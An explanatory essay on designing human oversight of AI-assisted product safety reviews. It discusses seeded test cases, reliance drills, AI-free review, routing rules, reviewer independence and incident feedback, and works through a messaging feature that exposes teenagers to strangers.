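Airports check whether security officers are still alert by using software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, which the officer has to find. Officers also see threats more often and get feedback on whether they found them. At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

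Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. But 51 officers who rated a sample of the images judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. An officer who learns to recognise fakes will score well but may not be good at finding real weapons, which the study didn't measure.

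A product company could take an old launch that caused harm, change the names and details, and put it in a reviewer's queue. Seeding the queue this way would probably do more to measure alertness than to create it. In the earlier example, about four of nearly 1,770 approved launches were harmful. Planting 33 more would raise the harmful share from 0.2% to 2%, which is still rare enough for people to miss many of them.

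Seeded cases are very useful for measurement. The earlier audit calculations assumed that experts recognise half of the harmful launches they see, and seeded cases would replace that guess with an estimate. A precise estimate needs many cases, however. If one reviewer finds 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If ten reviewers together find 140 of 200, the range for the team is roughly 63% to 76%. A company can estimate its team's detection rate long before it can fairly rank individual reviewers.

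In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose deliberately putting a mistake in the AI's advice. In a product review, for example, the company might delete the most serious risk from the AI's assessment and see whether the human reviewer notices. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff, but they haven't tried the drills in practice.

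Hunter and colleagues also warn that someone may act on the false advice before the company can stop them, so a seeded launch must have no route to real users. They add that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to an outside AI that the company doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and starting with a simple warning for people who fail. Seeded cases also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

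### Cases without AI

People could also review a random selection of launches without an AI assessment, much as auditors redo a company's checks in re-performance. This would keep reviewers in practice and might reveal what the AI leaves out, since people without an aid missed far fewer events in Skitka's flight simulation.

Recchia and colleagues had ten people do their research without seeing GPT-4's answers. On average they were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten beat all 106 of the others, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to establish much, but seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved everyone's accuracy towards GPT-4's 75%, which would help weak reviewers and hold back the best ones.

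At 1,800 launches a month, reviewing 2% without AI would mean 36 cases. At eight hours each, they would take 288 hours, the work of nearly two full-time experts. So few cases would reveal little about rare false approvals, as calculated in the sampling discussion. They might also be too few to maintain reviewers' skills, since each member of a team of 20 would get fewer than two a month. Nobody has tested how many a reviewer needs to stay skilled.

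### Limits on what the AI can decide

A company could let its AI reviewer send a case to a person or ask for a second person, but never let it remove the last human reviewer. The AI's mistakes would then waste time or leave a case with only ordinary human review. The Swedish breast screening trial is the best evidence for this design, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The drawback is that people still have to read every launch, unless something other than the AI, such as fixed rules, clears the easy cases. Suppose rules clear 1,200 of 1,800 monthly launches, such as spelling corrections, and the AI flags 100 of those as odd. Experts then read 700 launches: the 600 the rules didn't clear and the 100 the AI flagged. They shouldn't see which ones the AI flagged until they have made their own judgement, or they may relax when reading the others.

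These rules would fail if they relied on the product team's form, as they did in the wi-fi example. The company can instead use evidence that the team doesn't write for the review:

- What the code reads, stores and sends
- Which users can see or contact each other before and after the change
- How many of the affected accounts belong to children
- Complaints about similar features

The form would still be useful, because a conflict between it and the code is a good reason to involve a person. Scanning code made privacy labels more accurate in the small study of Android developers, but nobody seems to have tested it for routing product reviews. The scanner would be expensive to build, and it wouldn't show how people might abuse a feature that works as intended. A team could also influence the evidence by splitting one large change into several that look harmless.

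### Time to think and power to refuse

Experts who receive 700 launches to review can still rush them. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made the pathologists they tested rely more on the AI.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline answers and on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were about people's experience of the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

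A caseload limit only works if the company decides what happens when the queue is full. Suppose each of the 700 monthly launches needs two hours of expert review. That is 1,400 hours, or about nine experts working 160 hours each. With five experts, the company can review 400 launches, and the queue grows by 300 a month. It can hire more people, launch fewer features, or loosen the rules so that fewer cases reach an expert. The last option is the cheapest and will always be tempting, so somebody outside the product teams should control those rules. Launches also have to wait when the queue is full, because the limit would let some skip review if they went ahead automatically after a week.

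Reviewers who report to the product team face pressure to approve a launch, because their manager may want it and may also decide their pay. Giving them a separate manager and the power to delay a launch addresses this. The FTC order on Facebook protects compliance officers in a similar way, by letting only an independent board committee remove them. The argument for independence is strong, but no experiment has compared independent and dependent product reviewers.

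Independence can also make reviewers too cautious. They may get blamed for a harmful launch but never for holding up a useful feature for three months. One compromise is to let an expert delay any launch for up to ten working days. After that, a named executive who doesn't run the product has to approve or stop the launch and write down why. Objecting should also take no more effort than approving, as the results of *Bias in the Loop* suggest.

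### Learning from incidents

An airport officer can get immediate feedback on a missed test image, while a product reviewer may never hear about a false approval. A company could number every launch, attach later complaints, injuries and emergency reversals to that number, and show them to the original reviewer and whoever maintains the AI reviewer. This would correct the belief that the AI is almost always right, if that belief is wrong, and build up the list of harmful launches that product companies lack.

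Linking an incident to a particular launch is often guesswork. For minor risks, the company can release a feature to a random tenth of its users first and compare their complaint rate with everyone else's. It shouldn't do this when the possible harm is severe. The comparison misses harm to people who don't complain.

Two problems could discourage companies from keeping records that link injuries to safety reviews. First, a harm often looks obvious afterwards, so managers may blame a reviewer whose decision was reasonable given the information available. Keeping exactly what the reviewer saw at the time helps with this. Second, the records could become evidence in court, and a company that keeps none has less to hand over. A regulator may therefore need to require them.

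### One feature, two processes

Suppose a video app lets people message only their friends. A team builds Say Hi, a feature that lets any two people message each other if they have commented on the same video. A 14-year-old who comments on a skateboarding video could then get a message from a 40-year-old stranger.

In a weak process, the product manager can cancel the launch at any point, but nobody gives her a reason to.

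| Step | Who knows what | Who else can stop it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form asks whether the feature is aimed at under-18s, and the team answers no | The team knows teenagers use the app, but the form doesn't ask about that | Nobody yet | The final form |
| The AI rates the launch low-risk | The AI has only the form | An expert, but only by choosing to look | A risk score |
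| The AI requires a block button and a spam filter, and the team confirms both | The team knows it has met the list | An expert, but only by choosing to look | A ticked list |
| Say Hi launches | No child-safety expert has heard of it | An expert, once someone reports a problem | An approval with no name on it |
| A mother reports that a man asked her daughter for photos | Customer support knows about the man but not about the review | An expert, if support passes on the report | A closed support ticket |

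Everyone here has told the truth. The feature was for all users, and the team did meet both requirements.

A stronger process combines several of the designs above.

| Step | Who knows what | Who else can stop it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares the form with the code and account data | The company knows that strangers could message 2 million teenagers | Nobody yet | The code version, the findings and every draft of the form |
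| A fixed rule sends any change in who can contact children to a child-safety expert | The expert has the form and the findings, but not the AI's assessment | The expert | The rule that applied |
| The expert does her research, lists the risks, and then sees the AI's list | She has listed grooming, and the AI adds that profiles show school names | The expert | Both lists, with her reasons for any changes |
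| She delays the launch until the team blocks messages to under-18s from strangers | The team knows what to change and why | The expert, then an executive outside the product team | A signed decision |
| The team makes the change, the expert checks it, and Say Hi launches | Customer support knows to attach any complaints to this launch | The expert, who can have the feature switched off | An approval in the expert's name |
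| A mother reports that a man asked her daughter for photos | The expert learns that the girl had signed up as a 19-year-old | The expert | A complaint attached to the original review |

A girl comes to harm in both versions. The stronger process protects teenagers whose ages the company knows, but this girl's real age wasn't in the code or the account data. The expert finds out quickly, though, and can switch the feature off while the company looks for other accounts with false ages. She can also plant a similar case in a colleague's queue later.

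The weak review might take the team 20 minutes. The stronger one could easily take a week and require two days of an expert's time, and it works only if somebody has written the rule about contact with children. A company can't give every change that much attention, and most changes don't need it.

### Changes that need no person

A change could reasonably launch without a person's approval if software can confirm three things from the code itself. The change doesn't affect who can see, contact or pay whom. It doesn't affect what data the company collects, how it uses that data, or any default setting. And the company can undo it within minutes without leaving lasting harm. Some examples are:

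- Correcting a spelling mistake on a help page
- Making a page load faster without changing what it shows
- Fixing a crash so that a feature works as it did when an expert approved it
- Changing the colour of a button that has nothing to do with payment, privacy or safety

An AI reviewer could still flag any of these for a person to read, and people should audit a random sample. An expert should occasionally look at the product as a whole, because 50 harmless changes can add up to a harmful one.

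The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Moving the button for reporting abuse from the main screen into a menu might take one line of code and look like a layout change. A person should review it, because a frightened 14-year-old may not find the button.
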